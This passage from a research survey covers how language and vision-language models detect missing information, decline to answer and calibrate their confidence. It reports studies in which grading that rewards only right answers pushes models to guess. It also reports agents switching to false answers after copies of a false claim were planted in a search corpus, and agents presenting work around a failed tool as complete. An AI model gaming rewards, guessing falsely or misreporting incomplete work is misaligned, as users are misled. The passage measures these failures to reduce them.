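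They explain the gap by how attention works. At each step, the model compares a query vector $q$ with a key vector $k_j$ for each token already in its context and gives that token the weight

$$\alpha_j=\frac{e^{q\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}{\sum_i e^{q\cdot k_i/\sqrt d}}$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. An inserted sentence has tokens with keys, so the model can attend to it. A deleted line leaves no tokens in the edited copy, so there is nothing at that place to attend to. To test this, the researchers put a "missing line" marker at each gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 67% to 83%, and its score on code changes from 36% to 65%.

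The result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. A marker also shows the model where to look, so the model doesn't have to compare the two texts line by line. The insertion test has a similar problem, because a sentence about Harry Potter stands out in a poem even without the original for comparison. The deleted line also has keys in the original text, so the model may instead have trouble checking that no line in the copy matches it.

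Scores also varied widely by type of text. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned before answering, it scored 96% on number sequences and 73% on poems but only 40% on code changes. A deleted line leaves nothing to attend to in any of the three, so something else about the text must also affect the difficulty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is well behind current models, but AbsenceBench's official leaderboard, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still listed only the original models in June 2026.

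AbsenceBench is also easier than retrieval because the model has the complete original. A model with the museum passage has no complete version showing where the appointment date should be, so it has to work out from the question what the passage ought to contain.

Models overlook answers more easily in long inputs. In *CorporateBench*, Labutov (2026) tested five models on simulated company archives, the largest with more than 230,000 documents. The models did worse as the archives approached realistic size. The study measured accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the models also became less confident.

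### Turning a gap into a list of checks

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether models detect omissions without an original to compare. AI scribes write clinical notes from recorded consultations, and a second model often checks the notes against the transcripts. The researchers removed a fact from some correct notes and added or altered one in others. Eight versions of the checker rated the flawed note below the correct one at rates of 0.79–0.94 for added or altered facts but only 0.50–0.63 for omissions, where chance is 0.5.

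Rewording the prompt or taking a vote among several replies didn't make detection good enough to use. Having the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note did help. This replaces the open question "Is anything missing?" with a separate check for each fact. The better of the two methods at finding omissions caught 37% of the flawed notes, with false alarms on 6% of the correct ones. Omissions were especially likely to go unnoticed when the note mentioned the same fact elsewhere.

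In retrieval, the question determines which facts the documents must contain. Suppose a question asks who a museum's first director was and when that person was appointed, but the passage gives only the name. A system that checks for both facts can report that the year is missing. Without such a check, a long answer can hide the gap. *LifeSearch* (2026), a test of agents that write research reports, found that fluent reports often left out names, dates or figures that the user had requested.

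Google's product for searching company documents uses a similar check. Rashtchian and Juan (2026), in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG*, describe a component that compares the question, a draft answer and the retrieved passages, and identifies any missing information. If a doctor asks about a patient's medications, diet and allergic reactions and the search finds only the first two, the component requests a new search for "rashes" or "adverse events". The system answered 90.1% of questions correctly on FramesQA, a set of 824 questions that often require several searches.

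That accuracy doesn't show how well the system handles a question that no document answers. One of their examples also shows that a system can be too broad when it says information is missing. Asked which of two television finales was longer, a simpler system replied that the documents gave the number of viewers but not the running times. This may have been true of the passages it had received, but the improved system found both running times, so the full collection did contain them.

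### Deciding when to search and when to stop

A system could save time by searching only when the model is unsure of its own answer. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) tested the confidence signal this would require on three sets of medical questions:

| Question set | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 80.8% | 79.4% | 0.891 |
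| MedQA | 72.2% | 74.6% | 0.781 |
| MedXpertQA | 14.8% | 26.0% | 0.506 |

Confidence was no better than chance at identifying errors on MedXpertQA, the only one of the three question sets where searching helped substantially. Three sets are too few to establish a general rule. If many of the right answers on MedXpertQA were lucky guesses, no signal could identify them. The practical solution there is to search every time, which corrected 66 answers and made 13 right answers wrong.

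Sometimes nothing in the request suggests that a search is necessary. In *BlindToChange*, Pruthi (2026) asked agents for recommendations where a recent event had ruled out an obvious choice, such as a museum's temporary closure. The agents did up to 27.5 percentage points worse than when Pruthi asked about the event directly, even at high reasoning effort. In more than half of the failures, the agent never searched to check whether the relevant fact had changed.

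Agents that do search often stop too early. In 76.5% of cases in SeekBench, a study cited in *DoGBench* (2026), agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence.

In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) traced part of the problem to training. They hid every passage that revealed the answer to a question and told the agent that it could abstain. Qwen2.5-7B abstained 47% of the time. After at most 100 steps of training that rewarded only answers that were exactly right, it abstained 3–14% of the time. That reward gives a wrong answer the same score as an abstention, so the agent never scores worse by guessing.

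Even the 47% doesn't show that the agent detected the missing evidence. Every model tested abstained only 5–10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was available. But the agents often failed to find available evidence, and abstaining was reasonable in those cases too. The small difference therefore reflects both poor searching and poor judgment of the results.

Yang and colleagues also left the evidence in place and added eight reworded copies of a false claim to a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages. Agents based on four models switched to the false answer on 58–66% of the questions they had previously got right. The copies filled the top search results, and the agents tended to stop once they had an answer. Three agents examined more closely switched 25–34% of the time when they had found the original evidence and 70–85% of the time when they hadn't.

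A sufficiency check would not catch this error, because a passage with a false date still contains a plausible answer. Special training reduced the switching to 29–31% in three small models, but the models still found the original evidence only about a quarter of the time. An accurate reply would mention that several pages agree but the search found no primary source.

The agents in this study could only answer or abstain, so the results don't show whether they could describe an incomplete search. By contrast, *AgentAbstain* (2026) gives an agent credit if it reports that a necessary tool failed, marks which parts of its answer it couldn't verify, or points out that its sources conflict. It gets no credit if it works around a failed tool and presents the result as complete.

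Researchers could apply this standard to the museum question in three tests. In the first, they would hide Keller's biography from the search, and an accurate agent would report that it found no biography. In the second, they would delete only the appointment date from the biography, and the agent should report that the biography lacks the date. In the third, they would leave the date deep inside a long document, and the agent should either find it or specify which parts of the document it checked.

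## Letting a model decline to answer

A search agent that finds no date should report that it found none. Usually, though, a system has an answer and some confidence in it, and someone has to decide how much confidence is enough to give the answer. A higher threshold prevents errors but also discards correct answers.

### Coverage and risk

Two numbers describe this trade-off. Coverage $c$ is the share of questions that a system answers, and selective risk $r$ is the share of those answers that are wrong. If the system answers a set $A$ out of $N$ questions, and $e_i$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one,

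$$c=\frac{|A|}{N},\qquad r=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i\in A}e_i$$

Suppose a model answers ten questions. The table sorts the answers by confidence, and each row gives the coverage and risk if the system keeps the answers down to that row and withholds the rest:

| Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | Right | 10% | 0% |
| 0.95 | Right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.92 | Right | 30% | 0% |
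| 0.88 | Wrong | 40% | 25% |
| 0.85 | Right | 50% | 20% |
| 0.80 | Right | 60% | 17% |
| 0.65 | Wrong | 70% | 29% |
| 0.60 | Right | 80% | 25% |
| 0.45 | Wrong | 90% | 33% |
| 0.30 | Wrong | 100% | 40% |

A threshold of 0.75 keeps six answers, one of them wrong. Raising the threshold far enough to remove that error would also remove two right answers.

A low error rate alone doesn't show that a model is good at choosing which questions to answer. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of them right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The second model might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% it was most confident about. A fair comparison therefore has to hold coverage (the share of questions answered) fixed.

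### When a guess is worth making

The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Give a right answer 1 point, a wrong one $-L$ and an abstention 0. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is $p-L(1-p)$. Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which means

$$p>\frac{L}{1+L}$$

Applied to the ten answers above, the rule gives:

| Penalty $L$ | Answer if $p$ exceeds | Answers given | Score | Score for answering everything |
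|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 50% | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 75% | 6 | 2 | −6 |
| 9 | 90% | 3 | 3 | −30 |

The rule works only if confidence is calibrated. With a penalty of 3, a model with 90% stated confidence but 60% accuracy would answer and lose an average of 0.6 points per question.

### Why accuracy-only scoring rewards guessing

Plain accuracy gives wrong answers no penalty, so the threshold for answering is zero, and any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is one reason models keep inventing facts. OpenAI's post about the paper, also titled *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), uses the example of an unknown birthday. A guess has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

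*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version in *Nature*, proves that abstaining is never the best choice under any grader that gives 1 to right answers and 0 to everything else. Whatever the model believes, at least one possible response has some chance of being right. Of ten influential evaluations that the researchers examined, only WildBench gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and even its grading guide could rank "I don't know" below an answer with factual errors.

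They also ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, with and without a note that only right answers earn credit:

| Model | Note | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | No | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | No | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Yes | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the note, o4-mini has the higher accuracy, although it gives almost four times as many wrong answers. With the note, GPT-5-mini overtakes it.

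The same figures show how well GPT-5-mini had chosen what to decline. With the note, it answered about 62% more of the questions, but its right answers rose by only about 6 percentage points. Roughly 9% of the extra answers were therefore right, compared with 43% of those it gave without the note. (This is approximate, because its other answers may also have changed between the runs.)

Kalai and colleagues give a separate explanation of why models produce false answers in the first place. The first stage of training, pretraining, teaches a model to assign probabilities to texts. One can turn such a model into a classifier that labels a text valid if its probability exceeds a cutoff. Let $V$ be the valid texts, $E$ the plausible but false ones, and $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ the classifier's error rate on an even mix of the two. The rate at which the model generates false texts then satisfies

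$$\text{err}\;\geq\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

where $\delta$ measures miscalibration and tends to be small after pretraining. Spelling follows patterns, so a classifier can learn it and the bound is low. Birthdays follow no pattern, and each person has 364 wrong ones. In a simplified setting, the error rate is at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

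This bound doesn't make false answers inevitable, because later training can teach a model to decline. The scoring argument offers a reason why that training falls short. It establishes that there is an incentive to guess, but not how much of today's guessing results from it. More direct evidence comes from the search agents that abstained far less after Yang, Zeng and Li rewarded only exact answers. The incentive is also no longer universal, since AA-Omniscience's net score applies a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer.

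### Stating the penalty in the question

No single penalty suits every use, since a wrong answer about an elevator's weight limit matters more than a wrong guess at an acronym. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which include the scoring rule in the question. A model could then guess or decline depending on how serious an error would be.

They tested the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, along with a simple safeguard in which each model answered twice and abstained if it judged that its answers disagreed. The safeguard lowered all four models' accuracy on plain questions; GPT-5's fell from 0.49 to 0.42. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard, even though GPT-5's score with a penalty of 1 rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

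Stating the penalty helped even without the safeguard, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The models also declined more questions as the stated penalty rose, but still far too few. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have done better by declining every question.

Kalai and colleagues report that under open rubrics the safeguard helps at every penalty for wrong answers, including zero. At zero, however, they replaced it with a procedure that picks the better of two answers and never abstains. That result shows that a second attempt can improve accuracy, but scoring by accuracy still penalizes abstention. They also acknowledge that users rarely state a penalty, and that sorting replies into right, wrong and declined leaves no place for "I would guess".

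### Questions that researchers made unanswerable

These experiments used text questions that have an answer somewhere. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) built a test of questions about images and long documents, nearly half of them with no answer in the material. They covered or blurred images, hid pages, altered numbers, added contradictory captions and rewrote questions to ask for something the material lacks. The image part has 300 answerable and 253 unanswerable questions, and the document part has 837 answerable and 689 unanswerable.

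They score the two groups separately:

$$\text{answerable accuracy}=\frac{\text{right}}{\text{right}+\text{wrong}+\text{declined}},\qquad \text{unanswerable accuracy}=\frac{\text{declined}}{\text{declined}+\text{answered}}$$

A model that declines every question scores 0% on the first measure and 100% on the second. A third measure, the abstention rate, is the share of all questions that the model declines.

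The standard instruction doesn't mention abstaining. In the "confidence" condition, the model also rates its confidence from 1 to 5, and the researchers count any answer rated 3 or lower as an abstention. The stronger instruction tells the model that its developer will go to prison for its mistakes, and that it should reply "I Don't Know" if unsure. The table gives both accuracies in percent:

| Model and condition | Images: unanswerable | Images: answerable | Documents: unanswerable | Documents: answerable |
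|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard | 1.2 | 60.7 | 17.0 | 67.3 |
| with confidence | 26.6 | 57.7 | 52.8 | 66.2 |
| with stronger instruction | 41.7 | 59.7 | 71.2 | 64.6 |
| with both | 56.7 | 56.7 | 75.7 | 63.8 |
| GPT-5, standard | 4.9 | 68.3 | 2.0 | 62.9 |
| with confidence | 39.0 | 62.8 | 58.6 | 61.7 |
| with stronger instruction | 37.2 | 61.8 | 53.5 | 61.2 |
| with both | 42.3 | 60.8 | 59.0 | 61.1 |

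The rise from 1.2% to 26.6% came from the researchers discarding answers with low confidence ratings. Sonnet 4.5 still gave answers when asked how sure it was. On images, discarding the low-rated answers lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 3 percentage points for Sonnet, about one standard error, and by 5.5 points for GPT-5. On documents, it lowered accuracy by about 1 point for each model.

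Sonnet's ratings separated unanswerable questions from answerable ones much better for documents than for images. If the cutoff is raised so that only a 5 counts as an answer, Sonnet declines 77% of the unanswerable document questions and about 19% of the answerable ones. For images, the figures are 59% and about 34%. The published rates at all four cutoffs imply an AUROC of about 0.82 for documents and about 0.65 for images.

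Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude from the effect of the stronger instruction that models suppress signals of uncertainty rather than lack them. Their screening process supports this. Two vision-language models from the same family as those under test checked each altered question. The test included a question if both models called it unanswerable, or if they disagreed and a person approved it. Closely related models could therefore often tell that a question was unanswerable when that was all they had to judge.

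Sonnet may not have needed the threat of prison to decline. Another prompt asked it to assess what evidence was present and what was missing before deciding whether to answer. On images, it then declined 62.8% of the unanswerable questions and got 64.3% of the answerable ones right, better on both than with the threat. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, which didn't include the question about missing evidence, it declined only 1.6% of the unanswerable questions. On documents, the evidence prompt made it too cautious. It declined 82.8% of the unanswerable questions but got only 46.4% of the answerable ones right.

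Adding a second model to check the first had a similar drawback. With Sonnet in both roles and a single verdict from the checker, the pair declined 83–92% of the unanswerable image questions but got only 36–39% of the answerable ones right. The checker was told that approving a wrong answer is worse than abstaining, which made this result likely. No system in the study exceeded 65% on both measures.

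Models declined far more often for some problems with a question or its evidence than for others. With step-by-step reasoning and the stronger instruction, Sonnet declined 79% of image questions that asked for something impossible, but only 26% of those where parts of the image were masked or cropped. It declined 86% of document questions when the evidence was removed and 38% when a caption contradicted the evidence.

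Some of the "failures" on documents are debatable. The contradictory caption leaves the original evidence in place, so an answer based on that evidence could be reasonable. An altered number may look normal and leave the page sufficient in Joren and colleagues' sense, so a model that has never seen the original can't be expected to detect the change.

### When sight, sound and text disagree

The *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (March 2026) tests contradictions more systematically. Each of its 255 questions comes with a video, a sound and a written description of the same thing, such as a barking dog, and asks for a fact about it. The researchers replaced one, two or all three inputs with material about other things. The answer options always included abstaining, and human annotators decided when that was the right choice. These are the abstention rates on the half of the test with computer-generated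 video and sound:

| | One input replaced | Two replaced | All three replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0% | 1% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 6% | 20% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 18% | 44% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.0, step-by-step reasoning | 5% | 24% | 51% |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 3% | 5% | 15% |

All ten models in the study abstained more as the conflict grew, so they detected it to some degree. But the models that abstained most when all three inputs were wrong also tended to abstain most when one was still right. Step-by-step reasoning made Gemini 2.0 abstain less often in both situations, much as a lower threshold for answering would.

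The middle column depends on a debatable rule. When two inputs are replaced, a model may see a dog, hear a bell and read about a guitar. The annotators still chose an answer, presumably because the original input was usually the only one that supported a listed option. Outside a multiple-choice test, declining to answer would be sensible.

Accuracy depended heavily on which input remained correct. Averaged over the models, it was 80% when only the text was correct, 69% when only the video was and 36% when only the sound was. The models tended to follow the text rather than check whether the three inputs agreed.

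### Checking whether the answer changes when it should

A system can also look for unreliable answers by changing the input instead of asking the model how confident it is. Repeating the question unchanged often isn't enough. When Sonnet 4.5 answered Madhusudhan and colleagues' image questions, declining whenever ten sampled answers had no majority did worse than declining at random.

Bhattacharya, Kulkarni and Ganapathy (2025), in *FESTA*, make two kinds of changes. Equivalent changes, such as turning the picture gray or rephrasing the question, should leave the answer the same. Complementary changes, such as asking whether the cat is behind the car instead of in front of it, should reverse it. Let $q_{\text{same}}$ be the share of equivalent versions on which the model keeps its original answer, and $q_{\text{flip}}$ the share of complementary versions on which it gives a different one.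 The uncertainty score is

$$U=-\ln q_{\text{same}}-\ln q_{\text{flip}}$$

If a model keeps its answer on 90% of the equivalent versions and changes it on 80% of the complementary ones, its score is $0.11+0.22=0.33$. A model that says "yes" to nearly everything might keep its answer on all of the equivalent versions and change it on only 5% of the complementary ones, for a score of $0+3.00=3.00$. Repeated sampling would make this model look certain. Reversing the question reveals its bias, because "yes" can't be the right answer to both versions.

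On two sets of questions about the positions of objects, FESTA's scores separated right from wrong answers with average AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.88 across five open models. The best competing methods averaged 0.69 and 0.62, and the models' stated confidence averaged 0.58 and 0.53. The sets had only 143 and 100 questions. Qwen2.5-VL answered 95% of the smaller set correctly, so its AUROC of 0.92 on that set is based on about five errors.

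Bhattacharya and colleagues found that 16 altered versions per question were enough for a robust estimate on the visual tasks, but this still multiplies the computation needed for each answer. They tested only multiple-choice questions, and the method requires someone to know how to reverse the question. This is easy when the question is about "in front of" and "behind", but there is no obvious way to reverse "What does this sign say?"

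### What abstention training improves

A developer can train the model itself to abstain or leave the decision to an outside threshold. Earlier comparisons often favored training, but a trained model may make fewer errors because it chooses better what to decline or because it has learned to give better answers. Zhang and colleagues separate the two effects at equal coverage:

$$r(c)=\frac{r_0}{c}-G_{\text{ans}}-\frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

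Here $r_0$ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything. $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the number of wrong answers the method corrected minus the number of correct answers it made wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong.

For the ten invented answers, $r_0$ is 0.4. Keeping the top six withholds four answers, three of them wrong, so $G_{\text{dis}}=0.75$. A threshold changes no answers, so $G_{\text{ans}}=0$ and

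$$r=\frac{0.4}{0.6}-0-\frac{0.4}{0.6}\times0.75\approx0.17$$

This matches the one error in six in the table. Suppose the model then learns the right answer to the question it got wrong, but still declines the same four questions. Its risk falls to zero, although it is no better at deciding when to abstain.

Zhang and colleagues found roughly this pattern in TruthRL, a training method that rewards right answers with 1 point, abstentions with 0 and errors with −1. They compared it with thresholds on the original model, using three text models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. The original model would have got 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined wrong. For questions declined by a threshold on semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of repeated answers varies, the figure was 84.6%. It was only 59.5% for a threshold on token probability, so a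 comparison with that weaker signal would have made abstention training look much better at choosing which questions to decline. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers, with a $G_{\text{ans}}$ of about 5%.

They then trained models only to answer correctly, used a probe to estimate whether each answer was right, and withheld answers that scored below a threshold. At equal coverage, this method's average risk was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than that of two other methods that train models to abstain. The advantage over TruthRL came entirely from Qwen3-8B, which reasons before answering. On the other two models, the threshold method was slightly worse on average.

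A threshold is also easier to adjust. Raising TruthRL's reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0.5 and retraining changed its coverage by less than five percentage points in eight of nine cases. With a threshold, a developer can adapt the same model to a trivia game or a medical reference by changing one number.

This result qualifies Kalai and colleagues' argument, because a model trained only for accuracy can still work in a cautious system if something else withholds its weak answers. But accuracy training often weakened the signals in the model's own output, especially in Llama 3.1. The probe kept working because the researchers retrained it afterward. A person using a chat application has no probe and depends on the model to decline.

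The study didn't include images, but TIDE's training on blank and wrong images likewise beat an outside check most clearly at answering valid questions correctly.

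## Training vision-language models to state confidence

If a model stated an accurate confidence with each answer, users could decide which answers to check. Without specific training, a model's stated confidence is usually too inaccurate to use this way, especially on damaged pictures. Researchers have tried to improve it with reinforcement learning, in which a model answers each question several times and training makes the responses that earn higher rewards more likely.

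### A reward for accurate confidence

Reasoning models usually get a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. That reward stays the same whatever confidence the model states, so it does nothing to discourage overconfidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty, the squared distance between the stated confidence $q$ and the outcome $y$ (1 for right, 0 for wrong):

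$$R=y-(q-y)^2$$

If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The term $(q-p)^2$ disappears only when $q=p$, so the model earns most by stating the true probability. The remaining $p^2$ is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the model also has a reason to give its best answer. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right:

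| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

A badly designed penalty can make models less accurate. If the Brier penalty were the whole reward, a model could get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. The extra point for right answers removes this incentive. An answer with chance $p$ of being right, given with confidence $p$, then earns $p^2$ on average, which is never below the 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer. The extra point isn't enough with a logarithmic penalty, a common alternative that has no upper limit. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would earn $0.5-\ln 2\approx-0.19$ on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence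 would still earn 0.

Damani and colleagues tested the reward on text. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, after removing none, one or both of the paragraphs needed for each answer:

| Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Calibration error, six other question sets | AUROC, six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
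| With Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

A model that always stated 100% confidence would get the HotpotQA figures in the first row. The Brier penalty barely reduced accuracy. On new kinds of questions, the calibration error was still large but the AUROC hardly fell, so the model's ranking of its answers by confidence carried over better than its stated confidence levels.

Part of this signal was already in the model's output. The token probability of the model trained only on right answers had an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, slightly higher than the stated confidence after Brier training. On the other question sets, its AUROC was only 0.60, so Brier training did more than teach the model to state its token probability.

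The trained model also writes an analysis of its uncertainty before it states its confidence. When Damani and colleagues told it to skip the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding the analysis to the model trained without the penalty lowered its error from 0.37 to 0.34. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward rather than the analysis.

### Making confidence respond to noise

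In a vision-language model, confidence should also depend on the picture. In *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs* (multimodal large language models), Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) added more and more noise to the part of a picture that held the evidence. Accuracy fell sharply, but confidence remained stable.

Their confidence is not a number that the model states. They compute it from the probabilities of the $k$ most likely tokens at each of the response's $T$ steps:

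$$C=-\frac{1}{kT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p_{t,i}$$

If one token has nearly all the probability, the others have very low log-probabilities and $C$ is high. With $k=2$, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.31, while two of 0.5 give 0.69. (The paper describes lower values as more certain, which holds only for $k=1$. Its reward treats higher values as more confident.)

Du and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,936 questions, each with an original picture and a noised copy. To the usual rewards for accuracy and format, they added

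$$R_{\text{conf}}=\alpha\tanh\big(\beta(C-C')\big)+(2y-1)\,C_{\text{norm}}$$

where $C'$ is the confidence on the noised copy and $C_{\text{norm}}$ is $C$ after rescaling. The first term rewards higher confidence on the original than on the copy. The tanh function levels off, so the model gains little from making a large difference even larger. The second term adds the confidence to the reward when the answer is right and subtracts it when the answer is wrong.

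The training made confidence much more sensitive to picture damage. On MathVision, a set of competition problems with pictures, four kinds of damage changed the original model's $C$ by between −0.32 and +0.11. After training, the same kinds of damage lowered $C$ by between 0.86 and 1.39. Calibration hardly improved, though. On undamaged pictures, calibration error fell from 0.646 to 0.622 and AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.59.

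The second term may explain why. Its expected value is $(2p-1)\,C_{\text{norm}}$, which is linear in confidence, so a model maximizes it by stating the highest possible confidence when $p$ is above 0.5 and the lowest when $p$ is below 0.5. An answer with a 60% chance of being correct should therefore get maximum confidence, not 60%. Training on this reward can teach a model to separate its likely successes from its likely failures, but not to state the true probability.

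Du and colleagues report an overall accuracy gain of 8.8% on four benchmarks, but this includes the effect of a procedure in which Gemini 2.5 Pro votes on the model's answers and criticizes its reasoning. On MathVision, the training alone raised accuracy from 23.0% to 26.4%, and adding the procedure raised it to 42.4%.

### Separate scores for seeing and reasoning

To separate doubt about the picture from doubt about the reasoning, Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, train a model to write a description of the picture, then its reasoning and an answer. It also states a visual confidence $c_v$ and a reasoning confidence $c_r$. The overall confidence is their harmonic mean:

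$$c=\frac{2\,c_v\,c_r}{c_v+c_r}$$

The harmonic mean gives more weight to the lower score. If a model's confidence is 20% in its perception and 100% in its reasoning, the harmonic mean is 0.33, compared with 0.60 for an ordinary average.

The right answer to the question provides a target for the overall confidence. The visual confidence needs a different target, because the training data don't label the model's descriptions as right or wrong. Xiao and colleagues construct a substitute from two measurements. $D$ is how much the model's token probabilities for its description change when 80% of the image patches are hidden. $H$ is the average entropy of those probabilities, which is low when the model strongly favors particular words. Apart from small constants, the visual certainty is

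$$S=\log D-\log H$$

$S$ is high when the description depends on the picture and the model favors one wording. The researchers rescale $S$ to lie between 0 and 1 and penalize the squared difference between the rescaled value and $c_v$.

This target doesn't require the description to be true. When a model misreads a blurred 8 as a 3, its description may still depend heavily on the picture, and the model may still assign a high probability to the word "three". Xiao and colleagues compared $S$ with Gemini 3 Pro's judgments of 1,500 descriptions and got an AUROC of 0.746, so $S$ is a useful but imperfect guide to visual errors.

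They trained Qwen3-VL-4B on 12,000 problems and tested it on 13 benchmarks, adding the parts of the method one at a time:

| Version | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.6% | 0.524 | 0.421 |
| Brier reward, one score | 70.4% | 0.694 | 0.167 |
| Two scores, no visual target | 70.1% | 0.682 | 0.164 |
| Two scores with visual target | 71.5% | 0.751 | 0.121 |
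| Full method | 72.7% | 0.763 | 0.098 |

Asking for two scores made no real difference until the visual score had its own target. When the final answer is wrong, the full method also adjusts the penalty for each word of the description by up to 10%, penalizing words with low visual certainty more.

Xiao and colleagues weaken the theory behind their reward by giving the Brier penalty twice the weight of the reward for a right answer. If the model's stated confidence matches its chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is $p-2p(1-p)$, which is negative for any chance between 0 and 50%. An answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn −0.12 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a reasoning confidence of zero would earn 0. The visual target wouldn't prevent this, since the harmonic mean is zero whenever either score is. Average accuracy rose, so there is no sign that the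 model gave deliberately wrong answers on a large scale.

Training tied confidence more closely to the image. When Xiao and colleagues removed the images from DynaMath, a set of visual math problems, average confidence fell from 0.93 to 0.70 in the original model, from 0.94 to 0.53 after the single-score Brier training, and from 0.83 to 0.22 after VL-Calibration. A later method, *SAVOR* (2026), also rewards confidence that is grounded in the image and uses it to decide when a model should try to correct its answer.

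### Comparing answers instead of setting a target

Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, avoid absolute targets. The model answers each question eight times, each time stating its confidence. For every pair of a right answer $i$ and a wrong answer $j$ to the same question, it receives the penalty

$$\max\big(0,\;0.05-(c_i-c_j)\big)$$

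which disappears once the right answer's confidence is at least 0.05 higher. Another penalty compares a clean picture with a damaged copy:

$$\max\big(0,\;m+\alpha s-(c_{\text{clean}}-c_{\text{damaged}})\big)$$

Here $s$ is the severity of the damage, and $m+\alpha s$ is the required drop in confidence. If that drop is 0.10 and the model's stated confidence falls from 0.80 for the clean picture to 0.78 for the damaged copy, the penalty is 0.08.

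Cui and colleagues compared the combined method with ordinary reinforcement learning on six benchmarks, averaging over clean, mildly damaged and severely damaged pictures:

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, with both penalties | Calibration error, ordinary | Calibration error, with both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-3.5-8B | 43.8% | 54.4% | 0.359 | 0.311 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 51.4% | 58.0% | 0.329 | 0.294 |
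| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.6% | 63.4% | 0.330 | 0.284 |

The models probably didn't learn to judge how much the damage mattered. It barely affected their accuracy. The ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was 63.0% accurate on clean pictures and 61.8% accurate on severely damaged ones. A calibrated model would lower its average confidence by about one percentage point, so requiring a larger drop could make its confidence less accurate. Used alone, the penalty for damaged pictures cut this model's calibration error by 0.024 on clean pictures and 0.026 on severely damaged ones. These similar gains suggest that the penalty mainly lowered confidence in general, which helps any overconfident model.

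Higher accuracy explains much of the remaining improvement. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. InternVL's average confidence would then have risen from about 0.80 to 0.86, and its calibration would have improved only because its accuracy rose more. Cui and colleagues didn't report AUROC, which would have shown whether the ranking penalty made the model better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. They also didn't compare their method with the Brier reward.

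### Does confidence depend on the written reasoning?

In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that writes a description, reasons about it and then states 90% confidence has judged its own work. They changed the text that Qwen3-VL-4B and its VL-Calibration version had written and measured the effect on confidence.

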